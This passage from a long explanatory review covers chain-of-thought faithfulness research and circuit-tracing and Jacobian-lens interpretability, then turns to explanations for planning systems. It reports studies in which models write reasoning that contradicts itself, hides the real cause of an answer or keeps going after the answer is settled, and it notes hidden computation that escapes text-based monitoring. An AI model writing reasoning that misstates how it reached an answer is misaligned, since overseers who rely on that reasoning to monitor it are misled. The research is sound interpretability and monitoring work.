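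Both tests can mislead. As with the pens, deleting a step can leave the answer unchanged even if the answer relied on that step in the original trace. If the answer does change, the model may only be reacting to text it would never have written.

Written reasoning can be true even if the model would have given the same answer without it. A model that writes "I remember this exercise, and the answer is 8" may be accurately describing how it got the answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning mostly left the answer unchanged when the model already strongly favoured one option, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when the model had only a weak preference. Researchers should therefore measure whether reasoning changes the answer separately from whether it is faithful.

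### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Hint tests are designed to mislead a model, so they don't show how often unfaithful reasoning occurs in normal use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding hints or editing the model's text. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where one answer has to be yes and the other no. Fifteen models answered each question ten times.

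One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it did not use the hemispheres in its reasoning. It wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no. Across 200 responses to each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

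Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points across all similar questions, and the question with the lower accuracy had to be the one whose correct answer went against that leaning. The rates varied widely:

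| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Models trained to reason at length did best, but more reasoning was not always better. The last row is for a limit of 1,024 thinking tokens, and the rate was slightly higher with a limit of 64,000. In some cases, the model declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit but invented reasons for a yes or a no under the higher one.

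In one common pattern, a model changed the facts between its two responses. For example, it would give the same film different release dates, so that the same answer seemed right both times. If the model was already leaning towards that answer, the date was not the real reason for it, and the written reasoning replaced the real cause with a false one.

However, the leaning may not have come first. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a question's wording might affect which facts a model recalls, and that those facts might then determine the answer. The reasoning would then be inconsistent, but not made up to fit the answer. They consider this less likely, partly because they detected some of the leaning in the network's internal activity before the reasoning began, but they call their evidence preliminary.

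The test detects only reasoning that leads to contradictory answers. A model passes if it reaches the correct answer first and then invents reasons for it, so the low rates don't mean that almost all the reasoning was faithful.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how early in a trace a model's final answer becomes predictable. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions, and predicted the final answer from each partial trace in three ways:

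- **Probe:** a small classifier, trained on the network's internal activity, predicted which option the model would eventually choose.
- **Forced answer:** the model had to choose an option immediately.
- **Reader:** another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which option it pointed to, or "N/A" if it did not yet point to one.

If the probe and the forced answers are right long before the reader is, the model's answer is largely settled while it is still writing as if the question were open. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

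They found a lot of it on MMLU, a benchmark that mostly tests recall. There, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

To compare the benchmarks, Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the reader's accuracy rose than the probe's. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so the mismatch was smaller on the harder questions but still present.

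In one MMLU trace, the question was what "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned a probability of more than 90% to the eventual answer before the model wrote anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. By contrast, on a question about the programming language Python, the probe at first favoured an answer based on Python 2, and switched when the written reasoning reached a relevant difference in Python 3.

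The forced answers provide evidence of whether a model could give its answer without writing out its reasoning, which the rollouts of Du and colleagues did not provide. DeepSeek-R1 could do this on many MMLU questions. If it stopped as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

Part of the gap between the probe and the reader may come from the order in which the models present their reasoning. The reader was told to report an answer only if the text pointed to one, so an honest argument that discusses every option before stating a conclusion would also delay the reader's answer.

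Boppana and colleagues also checked whether expressions such as "Wait…" reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces had about 2 reconsiderations, realisations and changes of course per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. Such expressions are therefore a sign of uncertainty, but not a reliable one, since they still appeared when the probe detected almost no doubt. They also did not consistently occur close to a shift in the probe's prediction.

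### Justifications requested afterwards

Barez and colleagues recount that when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools of adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. This explanation was plausible, but an analysis of the network found that the model had instead combined a calculation with something more like a lookup table of approximate sums.

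Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) looked for such mismatches on a large scale in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions and then wrote five explanations for each answer. Admoni and colleagues ranked the words of each question by how much each contributed to the answer and, separately, to each explanation, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

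For example, the words "sails" and "windy" contributed most to the answer "windy". An explanation that wind fills sails had a correlation of 0.25 with the answer, compared with 0.08 for an explanation that drew more on the words "calm seas".

The correlations were generally low, but they depended on the attribution method. On a set of common-sense questions, the larger model's explanations had an average correlation of 0.18 when the scores came from LIME, a method that masks random parts of the prompt and fits a linear model to the results. With a version of Integrated Gradients, the average was 0.42. The average correlation was almost the same for correct and incorrect answers.

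The two methods also agreed on the best of five explanations only about 20% of the time, as would be expected by chance. The method is therefore not yet reliable enough to decide whether a particular explanation is faithful.

The correlation compares the words that influenced the answer with the words that influenced the writing of the explanation, but it doesn't check whether the explanation is accurate. A model could draw on the same words both times and still misdescribe how it used them.

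Even so, these explanations show that plausibility can reveal little about whether an explanation accounts for a model's answer. Admoni and colleagues retrained the models to favour explanations with higher correlations, which raised the larger model's LIME average on the common-sense questions from 0.18 to 0.21. Three people then rated the plausibility of 80 explanations from the original and retrained models. Those from the original models averaged 2.92 out of 3, and retraining barely changed the ratings.

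### Is chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought counts as an explanation only if someone has tested it. They require each step to affect the conclusion, the conclusion to depend on the stated reasons, the text to include all the critical causes, and the reasoning to be sound. The last requirement is odd, as they partly concede, because a faithful explanation has to include any mistake that led to the answer, such as multiplying four by two and getting 9.

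Their best argument is that a network can work out an answer by several routes at once. To divide 24 by 3, a model may recall the answer, use a pattern from the multiplication table and do the division. A single line of text can describe only one of these routes, and if that route fails, another may still produce the answer. Better training might not solve this, because the mismatch comes from the design of the network. The hint tests and the contradictory answers show that the problem occurs in practice.

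People also rely on chains of thought for important purposes. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, and estimate that 21.7% base a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did so.

By contrast, Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that a model has to write down its reasoning when a task is too hard to do otherwise. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by Von Arx and Deng of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes the same argument. If the model can't find the answer without an intermediate result, and works out that result only in the text, then the text is part of the process that produced the answer. METR also considers complete faithfulness an unnecessarily high standard, because developers who monitor a model only need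 enough information to notice a problem. METR's experiments suggest that chains of thought may provide that information.

The evidence mostly supports the idea that written reasoning matters more to a model's answer on harder problems. Lanham and colleagues found that written working mattered more for harder sums, and Boppana and colleagues found less performative reasoning on harder questions. Du and colleagues found that small models' responses to AIME problems nearly always contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer, while responses to easier mathematics problems contained one less often.

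But a text can be necessary and still be a poor explanation. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to solve certain problems using meaningless filler tokens, and others in which models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning. In such cases, the model needs the tokens but doesn't rely on their meaning. Written reasoning can also be misleading when the problem is hard. Arcuschin and colleagues found that, in some solutions to difficult mathematics problems, a model jumped to the correct result through a step that it classified as illogical when asked about it separately.

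A third view treats the text as working information that the model stores for later use, rather than as a report. Du and colleagues cite an argument by Levy and colleagues (2025) that a chain of thought is better understood as "externalized computational state". METR similarly compares it to a scratchpad. A person's rough notes can show what the person was working on without explaining every decision.

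This view fits how reasoning models are trained, since rewarding correct answers does little to encourage a model to state early on that it is already confident. It also explains why a step can matter a great deal without looking important, which would help explain why the judges in Du and colleagues' experiment had such trouble finding the consequential steps.

It works less well for easy questions. When DeepSeek-R1 could already give the answer, it needed little of what it wrote while going through the options three times. The notes may also not mean what they appear to mean. The paraphrasing test suggests that one model's notes did in 2023, but that model wrote about four sentences at a time and had not had the training that produces today's long traces.

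The positions had moved closer by late 2026. Barez and colleagues now accept that chains of thought are useful for monitoring and may contribute more to the answer on complex tasks. They recommend testing faithfulness task by task instead of assuming it is always absent. Their opponents don't claim that the text is complete. The two sides still disagree mainly about how much an omission matters, which depends on the reader's purpose. A text that leaves out the teacher's hint may be good enough for checking the arithmetic, but it misleads someone who wants to know whether the model would have answered 24 without the hint.

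None of the experiments described here tested a model released in 2026, so there is less evidence about the newest models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Results from older models may therefore make newer models' reasoning look more informative than it is.

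## Can the steps be read from inside the network?

A model's written reasoning may misstate how it reached an answer, so we can look for evidence in the network itself. At each token position, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position. The numbers the network computes for a particular text are called activations. They change with the text, while the network's weights stay the same.

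### Reading the middle layers as words

After the last layer, the network multiplies the residual stream by a fixed unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which gives a ranked list of the tokens the network would predict if it stopped there. Suppose the user asks for only the price of the pens, without any working. If "4" topped the list in the middle layers and "8" replaced it later, the network may have calculated the 4 first.

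The method requires no training and very little computation, but it assumes that every layer represents information in the same way as the final layer does. This is roughly true near the end of the network, but the lists from earlier layers are often meaningless. An alternative called the tuned lens trains a correction for each layer so that its list matches the model's final prediction. This can hide the steps we want to see. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that the tuned lens tends to skip to the output when a prompt requires an unspoken intermediate step.

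Finding a "4" in the middle layers also doesn't show that the network used it to get 8. To show that it did, we need to know what the 4 affected.

### From neurons to a circuit graph

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for tracing these effects. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

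The first problem is to find units that mean something. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using units called features. Each feature is active on only a small share of texts, such as those that mention Texas. It reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

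aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗ aₖ, summed over all layers k up to l

Here xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, aₖ lists the activations of that layer's features, and ŷₗ is the imitation of the MLP's output at layer l. The transcoder learns the matrices E and D, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises inaccurate imitations and the use of many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

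Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model", which is easier to interpret but less accurate. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test used prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model. They add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, and they copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one. They also hold constant the values that the network uses to rescale its activations. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two versions work in the same way.

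With these values fixed, the direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to an "Austin" feature, which promotes the word "Austin". A "say a capital" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to the same feature, and an error term contributes −0.2. The "Austin" feature receives (3 × 0.4) + (2 × 0.5) − 0.2 = 2.0, and it becomes active if this total exceeds its threshold.

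These effects are the arrows of a circuit graph, which Ameisen and colleagues call an "attribution graph". Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. By contrast, every node in the token influence graphs described earlier is a piece of text.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is to prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence on the output along all routes, using the same kind of sum as CAGE, and remove the least influential nodes and arrows. Their default setting removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes. Researchers label the features by reading texts that activate them, then group related ones by hand.

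The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the first feature's predicted influence on the second and the measured effect of switching the first off.

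### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first, but the model might have memorised a similar sentence instead.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas in the graph, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. "Dallas" features activated the "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes names of capitals. Both groups then promoted "Austin". A direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" existed alongside this two-step route.

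The researchers tested the routes by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" group, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group instead, the model's completions were not capitals.

The most convincing test replaced the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues substituted the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland for the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the "Texas" features had played no role in the answer, this substitution should not have produced the capital of California. Similar substitutions worked for places that are not US states, although some required stronger interventions.

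The addition example from the previous section also has parallel routes. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the size of the sum along one route and worked out its last digit along another. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 left the estimate mostly intact but changed the answer from 95 to 98. The experiment supports the separation into two routes better than it supports any exact account of the arithmetic. An answer of 98 would make sense if the model had added 9 to 9 instead of 6 to 9, but suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6.

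### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's greedy output was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for possible rhymes were active before the model wrote the second line. The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before that line, where features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit".

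These features also affected the words in between. In a separate graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that tend to precede comparisons. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced this part of the line with words that led up to "habit". So the model wrote "like" partly to lead up to "rabbit".

The plan helped to produce both "like a starving" and "rabbit". Once "like a starving" is on the page, it may well make "rabbit" more likely, but an explanation that only reads the line from left to right would miss the cause they share. The network formed the plan from the first line, before it wrote any of the second, so no later word influenced an earlier one.

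Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed the features for both rhymes and added a feature for "green", at one token position at a time. This affected the last word only when done at the line break. They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. For example, when they inserted "green" after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model wrote a line about a meadow.

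These results show that the model can write towards a planned word, but not that it always does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model computed.

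Some of the rest is in the error terms, which have no interpretation and no incoming arrows. In one example graph, features supplied about 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. The problem can be much worse on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

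Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why attention selected it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the important part, that attention picked that word because it had followed "Aunt".

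In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. In the trigonometry case from the previous section, the graph didn't show why the model had attended to the user's suggested answer.

The graph could in principle include attention. How strongly one position attends to another depends on the activations at both, so attention has to be attributed to pairs of features, one from each position, such as "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". With about 235 active features at each position, any two positions could have up to 55,000 pairs. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers published an extended version of the method that scores these pairs.

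A graph also shows only active features, although inactive ones can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, but features for a familiar name suppress them. To explain why the model answered at all, someone would have to know which inactive features to look for. Ameisen and colleagues found these by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

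The biggest obstacle for long outputs is that each graph explains the prediction of a single token. Covering every token in an average trace from *Thought Anchors* would take about 4,200 graphs, and a person would have to interpret each one.

One could instead use resampling to find a sentence that changed the answer, then make graphs only for the first tokens of that sentence. The graphs would still not explain the random draws between tokens.

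### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used a less detailed method that is much easier to apply to long texts. Like the logit lens, their Jacobian lens gives a ranked list of words for each layer, but it corrects for differences in how layers represent information.

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final layer would change if a number in an earlier layer changed slightly. Gurnee and colleagues calculate the effect of each token position on itself and all later positions, then average the results over 1,000 prompts:

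Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t over positions t, later or equal positions t′, and prompts

word scores at layer l = softmax(W × norm(Jₗ hₗ))

In these formulas, hₗ is the residual stream at layer l, norm is the network's usual rescaling, and W is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens is the special case in which Jₗ leaves hₗ unchanged. A derivative from a single prompt would mix the model's general readiness to produce a word with how it uses the concept in that particular prompt. Averaging over prompts isolates the general readiness. The word doesn't have to come next, or appear in the output at all.

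For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the word "spider". Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the part of the activation that corresponds to "spider" for the part that corresponds to "ant" and left the rest unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. This is the same kind of test as replacing Texas with California, but it doesn't need a transcoder.

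They repeated the experiment on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, each time replacing that step with another of the same kind. The answer changed to match in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Replacing the intermediate steps took effect earlier in the network than replacing the answers themselves, which suggests that the model used the intermediate step before it had an answer. This counts against the objection that the "spider" pattern might already contain some of the answer "8", so that replacing it would change the answer directly.

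The method also provided new evidence of planning. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the Jacobian lens showed "fight" before the model began the next line, and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changed, much as the words before "rabbit" did in the other poem.

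### When a visible concept plays no part

A concept can appear in the Jacobian lens without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether they asked the model to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. The model called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

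To continue the text, the model must therefore have relied on information about the language that the lens didn't capture. Someone who saw "Spanish" in the lens and concluded that it explained the next word would have been wrong, even though the model was writing Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar division when they suppressed the ten strongest concepts in the lens at each position. With the strongest form of this intervention, Sonnet 4.5 got almost none of the two-step questions right. It still did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, finding answers in a text and answering multiple-choice questions. Its performance on school mathematics fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. This fits the view from the previous section that written steps serve as working storage.

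These concepts make up only a small part of the activations. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate step from the average activations on related prompts. They split each representation into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The first part made up about 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers blocked its effect on the part that the lens can read.

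Gurnee and colleagues compare these concepts to a "global workspace", a term from a theory of how the human brain makes information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences, and the evidence about intermediate steps doesn't depend on the comparison. *J-Space*, an explainer from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example with an open model.

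A list of words is a less complete explanation than a circuit graph. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" are informative, but the list doesn't show how the model combined them. The basic method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. Some lists from later layers make no sense either.

The advantage of the lens is that, once researchers have calculated the matrices for a model, each reading takes only one matrix multiplication per layer. They could therefore apply the lens to an entire trace, then run interventions or make circuit graphs only where an interesting concept appears.

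### Reasoning that never reaches the page

The Jacobian lens can also follow a calculation that the model doesn't write down. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it answered 49 directly. At the last position before the answer, 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42 several layers later, and 49 only near the end of the network. The researchers confirmed this order by altering the activations at different depths.

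In another test, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The copied sentence gave no sign of the calculation, so anyone explaining the model's behaviour from its text alone would have missed it, as would any method that only deletes or resamples sentences.

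A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one forward pass, because the pass has a fixed number of layers. A calculation with more steps than the layers allow has to continue at a later token. The model can retrieve some earlier activations through attention, but only the token it has just written passes from its last layer back to its first. That token carries far less information than the activations that produced it.

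Some experimental models remove this restriction. Coconut, a method from researchers at Meta (2024), feeds the last layer's activations back in as the next input without turning them into a word. The researchers tested it on GPT-2, a small model by current standards. For a problem whose answer was 3 × 3 × 60, they decoded the first hidden step into tokens and found both "180" and "9" among the top ones. These are the results of 3 × 60 and 3 × 3, two possible first steps in the multiplication.

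A written trace would normally have started with one or the other. If a hidden step can hold both, describing it as a single line of reasoning may leave out an alternative that the model still represented. One decoded example can't show how often this happens. But if models like this become common, many of the methods in the earlier sections will have no written steps to analyze, and reading the activations will matter much more.

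### Are the features the network's own units?

A sceptic could object that circuit tracing describes the transcoder and not the language model. The features come from a separate network, and the result depends on choices such as how many features it has. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found features that were active on some of them, but none that was active on all. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. If "say during" is one unit in a small transcoder and several in a large one, it is hard to claim that either has found the model's real units.

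The choice of transcoder can also change the structure that the graph shows. For a prompt about the capitals of Croatia and Denmark, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the model did strengthen "Copenhagen" layer by layer, the simpler graph is wrong about how the model worked.

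People who label features also make mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues at first took a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5, because the texts they had looked at fit both descriptions. They noticed the mistake because they could test the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers, but nobody can test a feature related to refusing requests that exhaustively.

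When researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" in the original model, it produced "Sacramento". A transcoder that had merely invented its own units would be unlikely to predict that. Researchers also found similar intermediate steps and planned rhymes with the Jacobian lens, which doesn't use a transcoder. This supports the result, but the lens also comes from Anthropic and relies on the same assumption that concepts correspond to directions in the activations. The features may also be useful even if they aren't the network's basic units. A group of features can explain "Austin" if it carries the information "Texas" and the later computation uses that information.

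This reply supports broad claims better than detailed ones. Researchers usually intervened on whole groups of features and chose the layers where the effect was largest. Ameisen and colleagues found that interventions in the corrected replacement model and the original model had reasonably similar effects one layer later, but that the differences grew considerably over further layers. A different set of features might also pass the same tests. The published evidence therefore supports the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step in reaching the answer "Austin", but not the claim that every arrow in the graph corresponds to something in the model.

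## How are sequences of actions explained?

When a planning system chooses an action, several outcomes may be possible. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem with the example of an automated car that has been stopped behind a truck for a long time. A passenger may wonder whether the car is waiting for the truck to move, waiting for a chance to overtake, or dealing with a technical fault.

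### Why the most likely outcome can be a poor explanation

Many planning systems use a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the car, the truck and the oncoming traffic. An action is something the system can do in that state, and a reward is a number for how good or bad the result is. A policy assigns an action to every state, whereas a plan is a fixed sequence of actions.

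The system looks for the policy with the highest expected value, which is the total reward it would collect on average. The best achievable value V* of a state s satisfies the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = maxₐ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ V*(s′)]

Here T is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, R is the reward for that step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum includes every possible next state, however unlikely.

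Suppose, with invented numbers, that overtaking the truck earns a reward of +1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, because an oncoming vehicle may appear. Waiting always earns 0.5. The expected value of overtaking is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, so the car waits.

An explanation that describes only the most likely course of events would compare +1 for overtaking with 0.5 for waiting, which makes waiting look like a mistake. The reason for waiting is the unlikely bad outcome of overtaking. Overtaking would be the better choice only if the probability of that outcome were below about 2.4%. The most probable explanation in a probabilistic model has the same limitation, since it ranks histories by probability, regardless of how good or bad their outcomes are.

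Nashed and colleagues describe a robot that faces a similar choice. If it goes left, it has a 60% chance of reaching a goal worth −50 and a 40% chance of reaching one worth 80. If it goes right, it has a 99% chance of −40 and a 1% chance of 100. Ignoring discounting and the small costs of moving, going left has an expected value of 2 and going right has an expected value of −38.6. The robot goes left, even though the most likely outcome there is −50. Their analysis correctly identified the less likely paths to the 80 as the most influential.

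### Why this plan and not that one?

The passenger probably wants to know why the car is waiting instead of overtaking. Researchers call the alternative a foil, and an explanation that compares the two is contrastive. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes a method that turns the foil into a constraint. The planner computes the best plan that includes the action the user expected, and the explanation compares it with the original plan. For the car, the comparison is −1.1 against 0.5, and the passenger can see that the difference comes from the oncoming traffic.

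*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the simpler example of a vehicle that takes road A. If every other route would have taken longer, the explanation is that the vehicle took road A to save time.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods for agents that learn from rewards that replace one or more actions in a sequence and compare the resulting rewards. In one method, the user suggests an action and the agent's own policy continues from there, much as a language model continues from a changed step in resampling. *TalkToAgent* (2025) extends the comparison to actions that last for some time, styles of behaviour such as "calm" or "bold", and entirely different policies.

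A user may instead want to know what would have to change for their preferred plan to work. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) looks for the smallest changes to the starting situation, available actions or goals that would allow a plan with the properties the user wants. The 2.4% threshold is a similar answer for the car.

People often leave the foil unstated. "Why did you open the door?" could mean "instead of leaving it closed" or "instead of opening the window", and each meaning calls for a different answer. A system can guess that the foil is a small change to what it did, or it can ask the user.

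### Correcting the user's model of the task

Sometimes the user understands the planner's reasoning but is wrong about the facts. For example, a delivery van might take a long route because a bridge has closed. A customer who doesn't know about the closure will think the route is a mistake, and explaining how the planner searched for routes won't help.

In model reconciliation, which Chakraborti and colleagues review, the system explains a plan by correcting the user's mental model of the task. It compares its own model with the user's and searches for the smallest set of corrections that would make the plan look right to the user. For example, a customer might be wrong about a bridge, and also about a speed limit and a toll elsewhere. If correcting the mistake about the bridge is enough to make the plan look right, the system mentions only the bridge.

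There can be more than one smallest correction, and Chakraborti and colleagues report that users value some more than others that are theoretically equivalent. The original method assumed that the system knew what the user believed, though later work relaxed this assumption. The system's own model may also be wrong. If the bridge has reopened, the explanation will accurately describe why the van took the long route but leave the customer believing that the bridge is closed.

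### Finding the causes of an action

Nashed and colleagues compute explanations from a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations for how some variables determine others. The researcher decides which variables may count as causes and which belong to the fixed background. In their example of a house fire, oxygen is necessary, but people would not normally name it as the cause.

For a planner, the variables are parts of the decision process, such as rewards and transition probabilities, and the equations produce the policy. The method changes a variable, recomputes the policy and checks whether the action changes. If the variable is a feature of the current state, the method keeps the policy and looks up its action for the altered state.

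If the loss from a failed overtaking attempt were 3 instead of 20, overtaking would be worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the car would overtake. The size of the loss is therefore a cause of the waiting. Other variables matter only in combination. Suppose the reward for successful overtaking could rise from 1 to 2 at most. That alone would not change the decision, but it would if the loss were also reduced to 10, since overtaking would then be worth 0.8. A responsibility score captures the difference:

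responsibility = 1 / (1 + number of other variables that also have to change)

The loss scores 1 and the reward for overtaking scores ½. The main algorithm in the paper, Mean RESP, builds on this score.

The method can produce four kinds of explanation, depending on which variables it tests. For the truck, an explanation might be based on the current state, such as the oncoming traffic; on rewards, such as the penalty for a collision; on transition probabilities, such as the risk of overtaking; or on future states, such as an expected gap in traffic. Earlier methods usually covered only one of these.

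The analysis can also reveal design errors. In one test, the robot earned points for each repair, so it could collect points indefinitely by returning for more repairs. The reward for one goal was then no longer a cause of the robot's route, because the robot would never reach that goal.

The time needed to test every combination of changes grows exponentially with the number of variables. Testing a random sample of combinations is much faster. Nashed and colleagues prove that this version can miss causes but never identifies a variable that fails their definition of a cause. This guarantee applies to the model of the decision process, so if the car's model underestimates the risk of a collision, the explanation will too.

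### Which explanations people preferred

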